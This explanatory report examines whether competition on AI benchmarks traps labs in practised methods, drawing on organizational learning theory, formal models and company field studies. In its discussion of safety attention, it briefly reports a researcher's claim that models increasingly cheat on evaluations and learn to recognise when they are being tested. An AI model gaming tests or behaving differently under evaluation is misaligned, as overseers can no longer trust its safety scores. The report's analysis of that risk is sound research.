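# Competency traps and benchmark-driven AI development

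## The competency trap and the part benchmarks play in AI labs

A competency trap occurs when an organization stays with a weaker method because practice has made it good at that method. The idea comes from research on how organizations learn from experience. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how an organization that gets good results with an inferior procedure gathers more experience with it, and so gains too little experience with a superior procedure to make that one worth using. The concern is that competing on public benchmarks may trap AI labs in the same way, keeping them on the methods they have practised most and drawing them away from safety problems that are hard to score.

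Levitt and March use the example of software. An office learns which of several systems to use while also getting better at the one it uses. If someone then compares the systems, the familiar one will probably come out ahead, but the result mixes what each system can do in practised hands with how practised this office is at using it. The office has specialized sensibly if the familiar system also has the most potential, but is in a trap if another system has more. Its records will look much the same in both cases, with the system in use working better each year. In this report, the incumbent method is the one that has been practised most, and a challenger method is an alternative that has been practised less.

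*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation (refining and extending the methods an organization already uses) from exploration (trying methods or questions whose returns are uncertain and usually come later). An organization needs both, and they draw on the same money and people. If it only explores, it collects half-developed ideas and gains little skill, but it can settle on a method well short of the best if it never explores at all. Exploitation brings results sooner, more surely and closer to the people who did the work, so an organization that learns from its results will drift toward it. An organization that drifts further than would serve it in the long run has an exploitation bias.

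More exploration does not always help. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes an opposite condition, the failure trap, in which an organization abandons a disappointing new idea before anyone has had time to get good at it, then tries another that also disappoints.

### Where scores enter a lab's work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. Kite AI's *On the Importance of Benchmarking in AI* (2025) distinguishes between using benchmarks to choose a model for a job and using them to guide developers in improving one. In the older form of benchmarking, which the statistician David Donoho calls the Common Task Framework, competitors use a shared public training dataset to predict the same thing, and a referee automatically scores their entries on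 test data they never see.

Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically supply only the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that each developer therefore chooses its own training data. Two models' scores can then differ because of the method, the data or how much each developer prepared for that test, and a leaderboard does not show which.

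A benchmark score can first affect a lab's work when the lab selects training data. Chen and colleagues describe developers who select data and plan the later stages of training with a benchmark in mind, for instance by collecting practice questions in the benchmark's format. Labs also use scores during development to compare versions of a model and keep the better ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that each round of testing and adjustment brings some information about the benchmark into the lab's choices.

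The role of benchmarks in release decisions is harder to document. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside safety testers often share a single access point with strict usage limits, and cannot run large evaluations in the time before a model's deployment. This shows that testing precedes release and that testers are short of time, but not how much weight a score carries in the decision. The role of benchmarks is clearer in announcements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, after an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 Pro, TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* (2025) judged the launch by counting where each model led. GPT-5.2 had a record on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles and led on several practical tests, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead on two broader indices.

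Comparing versions seems the most likely of these uses to produce a trap. Labs do it throughout development, and it gives the quick, close feedback that March associated with exploitation. A score that appears only in a press release cannot affect research unless people inside the lab have been working toward it.

### Goodhart's law, overfitting and lock-in

Discussions of benchmarks often conflate the competency trap with other problems, especially Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized this to say that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes three ways this happens to AI benchmarks. Developers train on public data that includes the test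 items, report results selectively, or tune a model to the preferences of the people who rate it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out results in which the effect of selecting for higher scores depends on the discrepancy between the score and the goal behind it. If extreme values are more likely in the goal than in the discrepancy, selecting for higher scores continues to serve the goal. As extreme discrepancies become more likely, further selection first stops helping and then does harm. In these cases the fault lies in the measure, whereas in a competency trap it lies in the choice of method. A lab could use the best available method to pursue a worthless score. It could also use a sound benchmark and still be in a competency trap, because a new method that the lab has had little practice with would score low even when measured accurately.

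Overfitting to a test is a more specific fault that produces a test-specific gain, meaning a rise in a benchmark score that does not carry over to similar tasks outside the benchmark. The crudest route is training on the test questions themselves. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from training on the test task, where a developer prepares the model for the type and format of the questions without using the questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a third route, adaptive overfitting, in which a lab repeatedly tests new versions on the same benchmark and keeps whatever happens to score well. A lab could do all of this while trying a dozen different methods, so misleading scores do not show that it is in a competency trap. A trapped lab may still be using the weaker method even if its gains carry over to every similar task.

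The competency trap is most closely related to lock-in. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and showed that chance events can commit an economy to a path that may be inefficient. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes two sources of such increasing returns: learning effects, which make a product cheaper or better as its makers gain experience, and network effects, which make a technique more valuable to each user as the number of users grows.

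A competency trap requires learning effects but can arise without network effects. Railway gauge is an example of network effects alone. Puffert writes that engineers mostly favoured tracks broader than the standard 4 feet 8½ inches, yet new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to. A new railway has no practice with any gauge, so habit cannot explain its choice. It matches its neighbours because trains have to pass from one line to the next. The counterpart in AI would be a lab that picks a programming library because everyone else's tools work with it. That lab would gladly change if the others did, whereas a lab in a competency trap would do worse after a change until it had practised, whatever the others did.

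### The claim in four links

The criticism of benchmark-driven development combines four claims: benchmark scores influence what labs work on, this influence favours the established method, labs neglect a better alternative as a result, and safety problems without good metrics lose attention. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, safety problems could lose attention even if no lab had ever overlooked a better method.

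That labs have a reason to work for the score is easy to show. In the model that Chen and colleagues built, each developer's payoff is

U = R(rank) − c(e),

where R is the reward for a place on the leaderboard, e is the effort spent on preparing for that benchmark, and c is what the effort costs. The score depends on e and on the model's underlying capability. Under the usual way of running benchmarks, they proved, this game generally has no stable outcome: at any set of efforts, at least one developer gains by changing its own. The result depends on the testing procedure. If the benchmark's organizers first tune every model on the same small amount of task data, further preparation buys very little. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of this common tuning, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

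A proof of this kind is about incentives, which labs may not act on. Better evidence would be a lab moving staff, data or computing power when a benchmark became prominent or a rival took the lead. Rising scores are weak evidence, because a model that improves in general also scores higher. It would count against the proposition if a lab kept the same research plans when the benchmarks changed, and ran the benchmarks only after the work was done.

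Theory gives reasons to think this steering favours established methods, and reasons to think it favours new ones. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an established method starts with an advantage because it has years of tuned settings, training recipes and computing infrastructure behind it, and a new method must rebuild much of that just to reach a comparable score. But a leaderboard is also a race, and March's analysis of races suggests the opposite. When many compete and only the top places are rewarded, reliable above-average work seldom comes first, so an organization gains by doing something unusual. Levinthal and March add that organizations that set their targets by the best performer in the field mostly fall short, and take more risks as a result. By that reasoning, a leaderboard should push trailing labs toward new methods. There is at least one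 large precedent in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that Chen and colleagues credit with speeding the adoption of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that now dominate the field.

A fair test would be to tune both methods equally and check whether their ranking changes. If it does, and labs had dropped the challenger because of its first scores, that would support the proposition. Evidence that challengers regularly beat incumbents soon after they appear would weaken it.

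The hardest claim to establish is that a better alternative has been neglected, and a competency trap requires such neglect. A lab or a whole field that works on one method because it is the best available is narrow but not trapped. Counts showing that researchers are concentrating on fewer topics cannot by themselves show that a field is trapped, since they would look the same if everyone had converged on the right answer.

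The typewriter keyboard shows how easily people skip this step. Levitt and March listed the standard keyboard, QWERTY, as a familiar example of people persisting with a procedure that may be far from optimal. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that it is inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. According to Puffert, they showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert also notes that they never answered the economist Paul David's explanation that QWERTY won through typing schools that taught touch-typing only on that layout. QWERTY may well have won because of its history, but it doesn't follow that it is a bad layout.

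Liebowitz and Margolis raised a more general objection, that anyone who can foresee a better technique stands to profit by promoting it. This objection is serious for AI labs, because a start-up or a rival can take up what the leader passes over. Puffert reasonably replies that foresight is usually poor for unproven techniques. Lotfi and colleagues concede that no one can observe the innovations a field never pursued, and compare the case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. That argument supports keeping some variety in research, but it is not evidence that a particular better method was neglected. Any given candidate is unlikely to be better, since most new ideas are bad, as Levinthal and March remark.

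A rival method would be evidence of a competency trap if, given comparable practice and the resources available at the time, it outperformed the established method by enough to justify switching. If the established method won that comparison, the result would be evidence against a trap. Methods that worked well only after faster chips arrived are weak evidence, because a lab that passed them over earlier may have been right to do so.

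The proposition about safety concerns safety attention, meaning the share of staff, research, testing and reporting that a lab gives to safety, and the problems on which it spends that share. Lotfi and colleagues base the worry on the lack of agreed standards for judging whether a system is interpretable or aligned with human values. People must argue these standards out, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. They fear that the field will settle on convenient scores, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, before anyone has checked that these track the real aim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise treats both safety tests and capability benchmarks as stand-ins that may fail under pressure. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the testing organization METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognize tests, so a good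 safety score may mean little even where the lab has not tuned the model to get one.

A metric may not be enough either. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) compared 522 prominent benchmarks with 523 built around organizations or games. The prominent ones came from industry indices, leading conferences and the documents that labs publish with their models. The organization and game benchmarks contained far more of the difficulties found in organizations, such as conflicting incentives and changing circumstances. The comparison shows that many tests for a neglected difficulty can exist while few of them are prominent, although these difficulties are not safety problems as such.

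AI labs could underestimate the risk of rare disasters for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Levinthal and March observed that people who work in nuclear safety tend to grow more confident than they should because they rarely experience an accident. An AI lab with a clean record could make the same mistake even if it used no benchmarks. To test whether metrics contribute, one could compare safety problems of similar seriousness and check whether those with an accepted score get more staff and testing, and whether work on a problem increases once someone devises a score for it. Sustained work on hazards that nobody can yet measure would be evidence against an effect of metrics. Even a clear difference would not prove that metrics were the cause, because a problem that is hard to measure is often hard to make progress on, and a lab may leave it alone for that reason.

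## Formal models of when learning settles on the weaker method

Formal models can show what is enough to produce a competency trap, because the modeller decides in advance how good each method is and can then check whether a learner who follows a given rule ends up with the best one. Outside a model, nobody can observe how good a neglected method would have become. Models give conflicting results on whether competition makes a trap more likely.

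### How much practice a better method needs

Suppose a lab's incumbent method scores 80 on some test and has stopped improving. A challenger method has a potential of 100, the score it would approach with unlimited practice. After n trials, where a trial might be one training run and whatever the engineers learn from it, the challenger scores

100(1 − e^(−n/20)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Each trial closes about a twentieth of the remaining distance to 100. The challenger scores 5 after one trial and 39 after ten, and it needs 33 trials to pass 80. A lab that always went with the higher of its two latest scores would drop the challenger after one trial and never see a reason to go back.

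Levitt and March argue that the risk of a trap depends on the gap in potential between the methods and on how fast the organization learns. Both appear in the general formula. If the challenger's potential is P and the incumbent's score is S, the challenger draws level after

n = τ ln(P / (P − S))

trials, where ln is the natural logarithm and τ measures how slowly practice pays off (20 in the example). The table compares the original challenger with three variants.

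| Challenger | Score after 10 trials | Score after 20 trials | Trials needed to pass 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential 100 | 39 | 63 | 33 |
| Potential 100, learning twice as fast | 63 | 86 | 17 |
| Potential 200 | 79 | 126 | 11 |
| Potential 85 | 33 | 54 | 57 |

Doubling either the learning speed or the potential raises the early gains from about five points a trial to about ten. Doubling the potential shortens the wait more, because a method with a potential of 200 is still improving quickly at 80, while one with a potential of 100 has begun to level off. This fits Levitt and March's remark that the status quo is unlikely to last when a new routine has much more potential than the old one.

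In the last row, a challenger with a potential of 85 needs 57 trials to overtake, and the lab gains at most five points by waiting. In this example, a lab is most likely to get trapped when the better method is only slightly better. Traps in which a lab loses half its potential performance should therefore be much rarer than traps in which it loses a twentieth, though even a small loss could add up if the lab used the weaker method for years.

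Levitt and March distinguish two kinds of fast learning. Learning quickly *within* a new method lowers the risk of a trap, as the second row shows, but learning quickly *among* methods, meaning that the organization soon decides which one to use, raises that risk. A lab that judges each challenger after ten trials will reject all four in the table, including the one that would eventually score 200. If it waits for twenty trials, it will keep two.

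However, a lab that switches to the original challenger gives up a total of about 917 points, compared with staying on the incumbent, while the challenger is behind. It recovers these points slowly once the challenger is ahead, and its running total doesn't catch up until trial 97. A lab that expects to replace both methods before then does better to stay with the incumbent, even though the challenger would overtake it at trial 33. In a field where methods go out of date quickly, this could justify a good deal of what looks like short-sightedness.

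The figures also assume that the incumbent stays at 80 and that practice with one method doesn't help with another. If the incumbent improves to 90, the challenger needs 47 trials to pass it. But AI methods often share data, code and hardware, so some practice may carry over. If the lab's existing skills are worth 20 trials with the challenger, the challenger needs only 13 more to pass 80.

### When everyone agrees too early

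An organization can also settle on poor beliefs because its members come to agree before they have learned enough. March modelled this in his 1991 paper, using 30 facts about the world, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people each start with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The model also includes an organizational code, March's term for the procedures, rules and accepted beliefs that an organization teaches its members. The code starts at 0 for every fact.

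Two things happen in each round:

- **People learn from the code.** Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialization.
- **The code learns from people.** It looks only at those who are right about more facts than it is. On each fact, let k be the number of these people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where p₂ is the code's rate of learning. With p₂ at 0.5, a margin of one person changes the code half the time and a margin of three changes it 88% of the time.

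Nobody in the model observes the world directly. The code improves by copying the beliefs of people who happen to know more, including their mistakes, and people improve by copying the code. Eventually the code and all the people hold the same beliefs, which can no longer change because no disagreement remains.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and found that organizations ended up knowing more when people adopted the code slowly. They did best by far when slow socialization was combined with a code that learned quickly. This is because the code can learn only from people who differ from it. Under fast socialization, someone who is right about a fact the code has wrong adopts the code's error before the code has learned what they know.

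Each person still benefits from conforming, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average individual's beliefs. March tested a mixed staff in which some people adopted the code with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1. The mixed organization learned more than a uniform one with the same average learning rate. But the fast learners got most of the benefit from knowledge that came mostly from the slow learners, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

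Turnover can have the same effect as slow learning. March replaced people at random with recruits who had random beliefs and so knew less, on average, than those who left. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code's knowledge after 20 rounds, because the recruits occasionally knew something the code did not. When socialization was slow, turnover reduced the code's knowledge, because people already disagreed widely and left before the organization had used what they knew.

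Turnover mattered more when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each round. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first, then fell to the level of guessing, because people who all agree cannot notice that a fact has changed. Replacing a tenth of the staff each round kept knowledge at a moderate level. March added that recruits whose beliefs were close to the code would help much less. This suggests that hiring people who learned the same methods at a rival would add little to an AI lab's range of ideas.

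This model is often cited in discussions of competency traps, but it omits their central feature, improvement through practice. Its remedies address early agreement, and in the earlier example one of them, turnover, could make matters worse if the people who left were the ones skilled with the challenger.

The results also depend on how people learn in the model. In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006) let people learn directly from one another and added knowledge that cannot be codified. They report that these changes both qualify and extend March's conclusions. *Replicating agent-based models* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) revisits March's study to argue that publishing a simulation's code is not enough to validate it, and that someone else should rebuild the model without looking at the original code.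 March's general point that an organization needs some disagreement to learn seems safer to rely on than any particular rate of turnover.

### Competition for first place

In March's second model, organizations compete for rank. Each one's performance is drawn at random from a normal distribution, whose mean represents how good the organization usually is and whose spread represents how unpredictable it is. March asked how often one organization would beat all of N identical rivals. If it were no different from them, it would come first with probability 1/(N + 1).

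In this example, rival labs' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A steady lab has refined the usual method, and its scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A risky lab has tried an unusual method, and its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The two labs' chances of coming first against different numbers of rivals are as follows.

| Number of rivals | Steady lab | Risky lab | Equal share |
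|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 29.3% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 26.1% | 27.4% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 23.0% | 9.1% |

Against one rival, only a lab's mean performance matters. A wider spread raises the odds of big wins and big losses equally, and the size of a win doesn't count. To beat ten rivals, a lab has to beat the best of ten draws, which is usually well above average, and a lab with a wider spread reaches that level more often. March showed that the mean matters less as the number of rivals grows, and becomes irrelevant in the limit.

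March also considered organizations that can choose their own spread. Weaker ones will take more risk because they have little chance otherwise, and this forces the stronger ones to take more risk too. He called this a powerful counterweight to the tendency of experience to eliminate exploration.

There are several reasons to doubt that a leaderboard would push AI labs toward new methods so neatly. One is that some labs can't risk a very poor result. Against ten rivals, the risky lab comes last 23% of the time and the steady lab about 4%, so a lab whose investors or customers would leave after one poor release will prefer to be steady. Levinthal and March summarize research that found a similar pattern in decision-makers, who take more risk as they fall further below their target, but become very cautious once their survival is in question. They also avoid risk when they are just above the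 target. If labs behave the same way, those that are well behind but in no danger of failing should explore the most, and those close to running out of money should explore little.

Levinthal and March point out that ability decides a ranking when it is based on a large sample of performances. Suppose the leaderboard above averaged 16 independent draws for every lab. The steady lab's chance of beating ten rivals would rise from 18.5% to about 66%, while the risky lab's would stay at 23%. Averaging reduces the effect of luck for every lab but doesn't change the steady lab's higher mean. The real effect of using 16 benchmarks would be smaller, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on others, so the scores are not independent draws. Still, a broad index should reward steady refinement more than a ranking on a single test does.

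A lab can also widen the spread of its results without usefully exploring. March notes that several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort, because the best of several results is likely to be high even if the average is lower. A lab could get this advantage in the kind of race March described by training many slightly different versions of its usual model and releasing the best, but it would learn nothing about other methods.

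### What learning overlooks

March's race assumes that an organization knows its chances and can choose its risks. Most organizations have only their own experience to go on, and Levinthal and March argue that experience leaves out three things, which they call the myopias of learning. Their mostly verbal argument explains how an exploitation bias could arise without anyone intending it.

Learning from experience favours whatever works soon and neglects the distant future. Improvement at one level of an organization also reduces the pressure on another. If engineers keep making small improvements to the current method, managers have less reason to ask whether it is the right one. Meanwhile, the organization loses its skill at changing. Ford, for example, drove down the cost of making the Model T so thoroughly that it had to close its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model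 A.

Learning from experience also favours results close to where people work, even when the effects on others are larger. An organization that explores alone bears the losses from its failures, but its successes spread to everyone. Each organization therefore does best by waiting to copy what others discover, but if all of them wait, there is nothing to copy.

Levinthal and March describe an opposing effect, in which research becomes more worthwhile when others are doing a lot of it, because an organization that does its own research is better able to understand and use what others find. An industry could therefore settle into a state where everyone explores or where hardly anyone does. They also point out that what is bad for an organization can be good for the wider system. If every firm is rigid, newcomers can replace the ones that fall behind, and the industry moves on to better methods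 without any individual firm changing its own.

As an organization gets better at what it does, it fails less often and so has fewer failures to learn from. It also promotes people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky, and these people tend to underestimate risks and overestimate their control. Their overconfidence does not always lead to exploitation. Levinthal and March note that overconfident managers may take chances that a better-informed manager would refuse, and that organizations sometimes benefit. The same bias could lead an AI lab to bet on an untested method.

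More recent work casts doubt on the idea, suggested by all three myopias, that managers would explore more and find the better method if they looked further ahead, counted the benefits to others and kept better records of failure.

### Why a careful learner can still end up with the weaker method

Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, asked whether short-sightedness causes the bias against methods that need practice. They modelled learners who plan ahead and explore extensively, including a fully rational one that balances exploration and exploitation optimally. They compared two kinds of alternative with the same expected value, one that starts well and gets worse with practice, and one that starts badly and gets better. Even the rational learner came to prefer the kind that starts well.

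Learners can settle on the weaker method because they correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. If a lab overrates a method because its first results were good, it keeps using the method, sees the later results and revises its opinion. If it underrates a method because the first results were bad, the lab stops using it and so never gets the results that would change its mind.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the same asymmetry appears in a simpler setting without practice. A learner tries an option whose payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After two tries, the learner takes ten more if the average is positive and only one more if it is negative, then averages all the payoffs.

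Suppose a learner's first two tries of an option average +1. Ten further tries, with an expected average of zero, dilute this to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner tries the option only once more, which dilutes the average only to −2/3. Bad first impressions therefore fade less than good ones. Across many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate below zero. Every learner calculates the average correctly, but the error arises because they try the option more often when it seems good.

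Denrell proves that this downward bias occurs for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The learner doesn't have to abandon an option that starts badly, only try it less. The bias grows when payoffs are more variable and disappears as the number of tries increases. If learners instead took larger second samples of options that started badly, their estimates would end up too high.

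More sophisticated learning removes only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with a reasonable expectation and adjust it by the right amount for the size of each sample. Their beliefs are correct on average, but when the payoffs and the starting expectations both follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners still underestimate the true average, and a minority who overestimate it by a lot make up the difference. Le Mens and Denrell (2011) had already proved that people's judgments can be biased even when they process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about.

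A lab can be right to pass over a better method. Suppose a lab has 100 trials and an incumbent method that scores 80 each time. A challenger scores 40 in each of its first ten trials. After that it either rises to 100 permanently or stays at 40, in which case the lab goes back to the incumbent. Testing the challenger loses 10 × 40 = 400 points. If the challenger improves, the lab gains 20 points in each of the remaining 90 trials, or 1,800 points. The test is worth running only if the chance of improvement is above 400/1,800, or about 22%.

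If one such challenger in five turns out well, the lab should not test them, because testing five would on average lose 2,000 points and gain 1,800. In one case out of five, though, the lab will have passed over the better method, and anyone who later looks only at that case will see a lab that kept using an inferior method because it was skilled with it. The lab is in a competency trap by the usual definition, but it has no exploitation bias, since more exploration would have left it worse off on average.

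In an article for Warwick Business School, Denrell reported thousands of simulations in which some alternatives improved, some declined and others stayed good or bad throughout. Even a learner who knew that an alternative would start badly and improve still chose to fall into the competency trap. A firm could avoid the trap by persisting with alternatives that look bad, but most of them stay bad, so Denrell concluded that no firm should try to avoid it. He also accused historians of hindsight, because they study Kodak, which stayed with film for too long, and pay less attention to firms that may have ruined themselves by investing in digital cameras too early.

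This goes too far as general advice. Denrell and Le Mens compared alternatives of equal expected value, so their result shows a bias against slow starters but not how much better a slow starter must be to justify the wait. The answer also depends on the horizon. With 200 trials instead of 100, a successful challenger gains 3,800 points, so a one-in-five chance of success has an expected gain of 760, well above the 400 points lost by trying it.

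Whether the test is worth making also depends on who benefits. Suppose a second lab could adopt the challenger if it succeeded. The two labs' combined expected gain would be 720 points, while the loss from testing would still be 400. The test would then be worth making for the field but not for either lab alone, which is Levinthal and March's problem of distant places. This assumes the second lab can use the method at full strength immediately. If it has to practise first, as it would in a competency trap, it gains less.

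Labs can also spend money to improve a challenger, an option that learners in these models mostly lack. *Exploration, Exploitation, Amelioration* (Kudinova, 2023) studies an agent who can do this while still learning how good the option was to begin with. In the standard version of the problem, the agent grows steadily more pessimistic while waiting for a first success. When investment can turn a bad option into a good one, the agent may also grow more optimistic, but may still get stuck. Being able to improve a method therefore does not guarantee that a lab will escape a trap.

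### Predictions for AI labs

The practice example implies that labs should be slowest to adopt methods with a modest advantage and a long period of poor results, and quick to adopt methods that are clearly better within a few trials. Labs could therefore have a record of switching quickly to large improvements and still be caught in many small traps. Making trials cheaper, for example through automation, would help only if labs used the savings to give each new method more practice. If they used the savings to test more methods just as briefly, they would continue to reject those that perform poorly at first.

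Denrell's results suggest a more direct test. If a lab took a random sample of the methods it had dropped after brief trials and tested them further, they should do better on average than the lab's records indicate, even if its staff had judged every result fairly. That improvement alone would not be evidence of a trap. A trap would require some of the retested methods to overtake the one the lab now uses, and an exploitation bias would require this to happen often enough to justify all the extra trials.

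Applied to leaderboards, March's model of competition predicts that labs will use more varied methods when many of them have similar scores and only first place brings much reward. It predicts less variety when one or two labs dominate, when the ranking averages many tests, or when a poor result threatens a lab's survival. Evidence that trailing labs copy the leader's method more closely as competition increases would count against applying the model to AI.

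Safety work could lose out under any of these conditions, because its benefits often come late and many of them go to people outside the lab. Benchmarks could worsen this disadvantage by giving capability research quicker feedback, but a safety test that gave equally quick and meaningful results could reduce it. The models do not show which effect is larger.

The models also do not show how common traps are. The 33 trials in the first example come from a learning curve with invented numbers, and calculating the real figure for a lab would require knowing the potential of a method the lab has barely tried. March's two models, published in the same article, show how much the results depend on what the modeller includes. In one, organizations lose variety as their members learn from each other, while in the other, competition gives organizations a reason to create variety. An AI lab is subject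 to both pressures, and only observation can show which is stronger.

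## Field studies of companies: measured improvement and the search for new methods

*Process management and technological innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) is the company study closest to the case of AI benchmarks. It followed photography and paint companies from 1980 to 1999, when many firms adopted ISO 9000, a quality standard dating from 1987. Under the standard, a company writes down how it does its work, and an outside registrar certifies that it follows its own instructions. ISO 9000 is one form of process management, in which a company maps its procedures, measures their results and removes wasteful steps.

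### Certified processes and new patents

Benner and Tushman expected process management to favour exploitation by making a company's routines more uniform and by affecting which innovations it pursues. To test this, they counted each company's ISO 9000 certifications and patents, and measured how far each patent built on knowledge the company had used in earlier ones.

As photography companies gained certifications, they took out significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to them, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. They also took out fewer moderately exploratory patents, which relied on familiar knowledge for up to nearly 40% of their content, and more patents that relied on it for 80% or more. Paint companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

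In photography, the number of exploratory patents fell, which is stronger evidence of reduced exploration than a fall in their share would have been. Extra routine patents can lower the share even if a company explores as much as before. For example, if a company takes out 20 exploratory patents and 30 others each year, and better organization allows it to add 50 routine ones, the exploratory share drops from 40% to 20%.

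However, the companies chose whether to seek certification. Managers who had already decided to focus on costs might have sought more certificates and funded less exploration for the same reason. Following the same firms for twenty years helps to rule out lasting differences between them as an explanation, but it does not rule out a change of strategy that coincided with certification.

A loss of exploratory patents does not always do harm, either. Paint makers were mostly trying to cut costs and use less solvent, and may have needed little unfamiliar knowledge. Photography companies, however, faced the replacement of film by digital technology. Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), tracked their response over a decade, using new products instead of patents. Companies with more process management responded less to new generations of digital technology, and the effect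 was larger for established film companies than for firms entering from elsewhere. A competency trap would produce this pattern, because the established companies had the most practice with film.

The effect may depend on how a company uses the standard. Naveh and Marcus (2006) studied 1,150 facilities that had implemented ISO 9000. They concluded that the keys to benefiting from it were to keep adapting it to local conditions and to treat its introduction as an occasion to rethink the business and try other new practices. This result does not contradict the decline in exploratory patents, because the study measured performance and included only facilities that had adopted the standard. But it suggests that measurement can prompt a search for new methods when managers use it that way.

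### How much exploration pays

A decline in exploration is a problem only if a company was not already exploring too much. In *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009) estimated the best balance between exploration and exploitation for 279 manufacturers in the 1989 Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large US companies, using data up to 2004. They counted words from March's definitions of exploration (such as "experiment" and "discover") and exploitation (such as "refine" and "efficient") in 258,513 Reuters news items about these firms. They measured performance by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Market value reflects what investors expect, so it can register the benefits of exploration before they appear in profits.

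For an industry with average research spending, their estimates give

effect on Q = 0.321x − 0.221x²,

where x is the exploratory share of the counted words. The curve peaks at a share of about 0.73, and Uotila and colleagues report that around 80% of companies fell below the best level. If the estimate is right, most large manufacturers had an exploitation bias.

The bias had little effect on a typical company's Q. By this formula, a firm that moved from a share of 0.5 to the peak would gain about 0.01 in Q in the first year. About 84% of each year's Q carries into the next in the model, so a lasting change would eventually add about 0.07. Too much exploration also appears to do little harm, since the effect falls only from 0.117 at the peak to 0.100 for a company with no exploitative words. Uotila and colleagues found a stronger curve in research-intensive industries, which would include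 AI labs. The effect there was large enough to matter financially, but there was hardly any effect in industries where companies spent little on research.

Counting words is a rough way to measure what a company does. Uotila and colleagues excluded obvious false matches such as "PlayStation" and "Internet Explorer", but their word counts had a correlation of only 0.52 with hand classifications of the business actions of 14 companies. In *The Long March*, Ugur, Belderbos and colleagues (2024) showed that measures built on March's original words are unlikely to pass standard tests of validity. They built a better measure from a larger vocabulary and again found that performance rose with exploration up to a point and then fell. The curved relationship therefore has firmer support than the 80% figure, which depends on where the peak fell under the older measure.

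The news items and the share prices also depend on a company's reputation. Investors may pay more for a firm that journalists describe as innovative, whether or not its research later succeeds.

### Practice, beliefs and the end of film

These studies measure the balance between exploration and exploitation, but a company can have a poor balance without being in a competency trap. *Knowledge exploitation, knowledge exploration, and competency trap* (2006) noted that there had been less empirical research on the trap itself than on the two activities.

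Research on aircraft makers bears more directly on competency traps. In the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, the management scholar Charlotte Ren describes a study of aircraft projects launched worldwide between 1944 and 2000. Companies could develop an aircraft alone, develop it with a partner or license it. Ren and two colleagues found that experience with one of these approaches reflected selection as well as learning, because companies kept choosing the approach that suited their existing abilities. Ren sees this as evidence of a competency trap, since such companies consider fewer and fewer options.

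The finding also allows a more favourable reading. A company that repeatedly licenses aircraft designs because it is poor at designing them may be choosing well. Similarly, an AI lab may get good results with its usual method because it hired people with a talent for it, and practice with another method might never produce results as good.

In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied how Polaroid, the instant-camera company, responded to digital imaging. Polaroid developed skill in the new technology early, but its senior managers believed that the company made its money by selling film and that cameras created demand for it. Digital cameras didn't fit this idea of a good business because they used no film. Unlike an organization in a competency trap, Polaroid had practised the new method, but its managers' beliefs about profit kept it from making full use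 of its engineers' skills.

The equivalent in an AI lab would be managers who refuse to fund a research team's promising alternative because they believe customers choose models by leaderboard rank. More practice with the alternative would not solve the problem unless the managers also changed their minds about what customers want.

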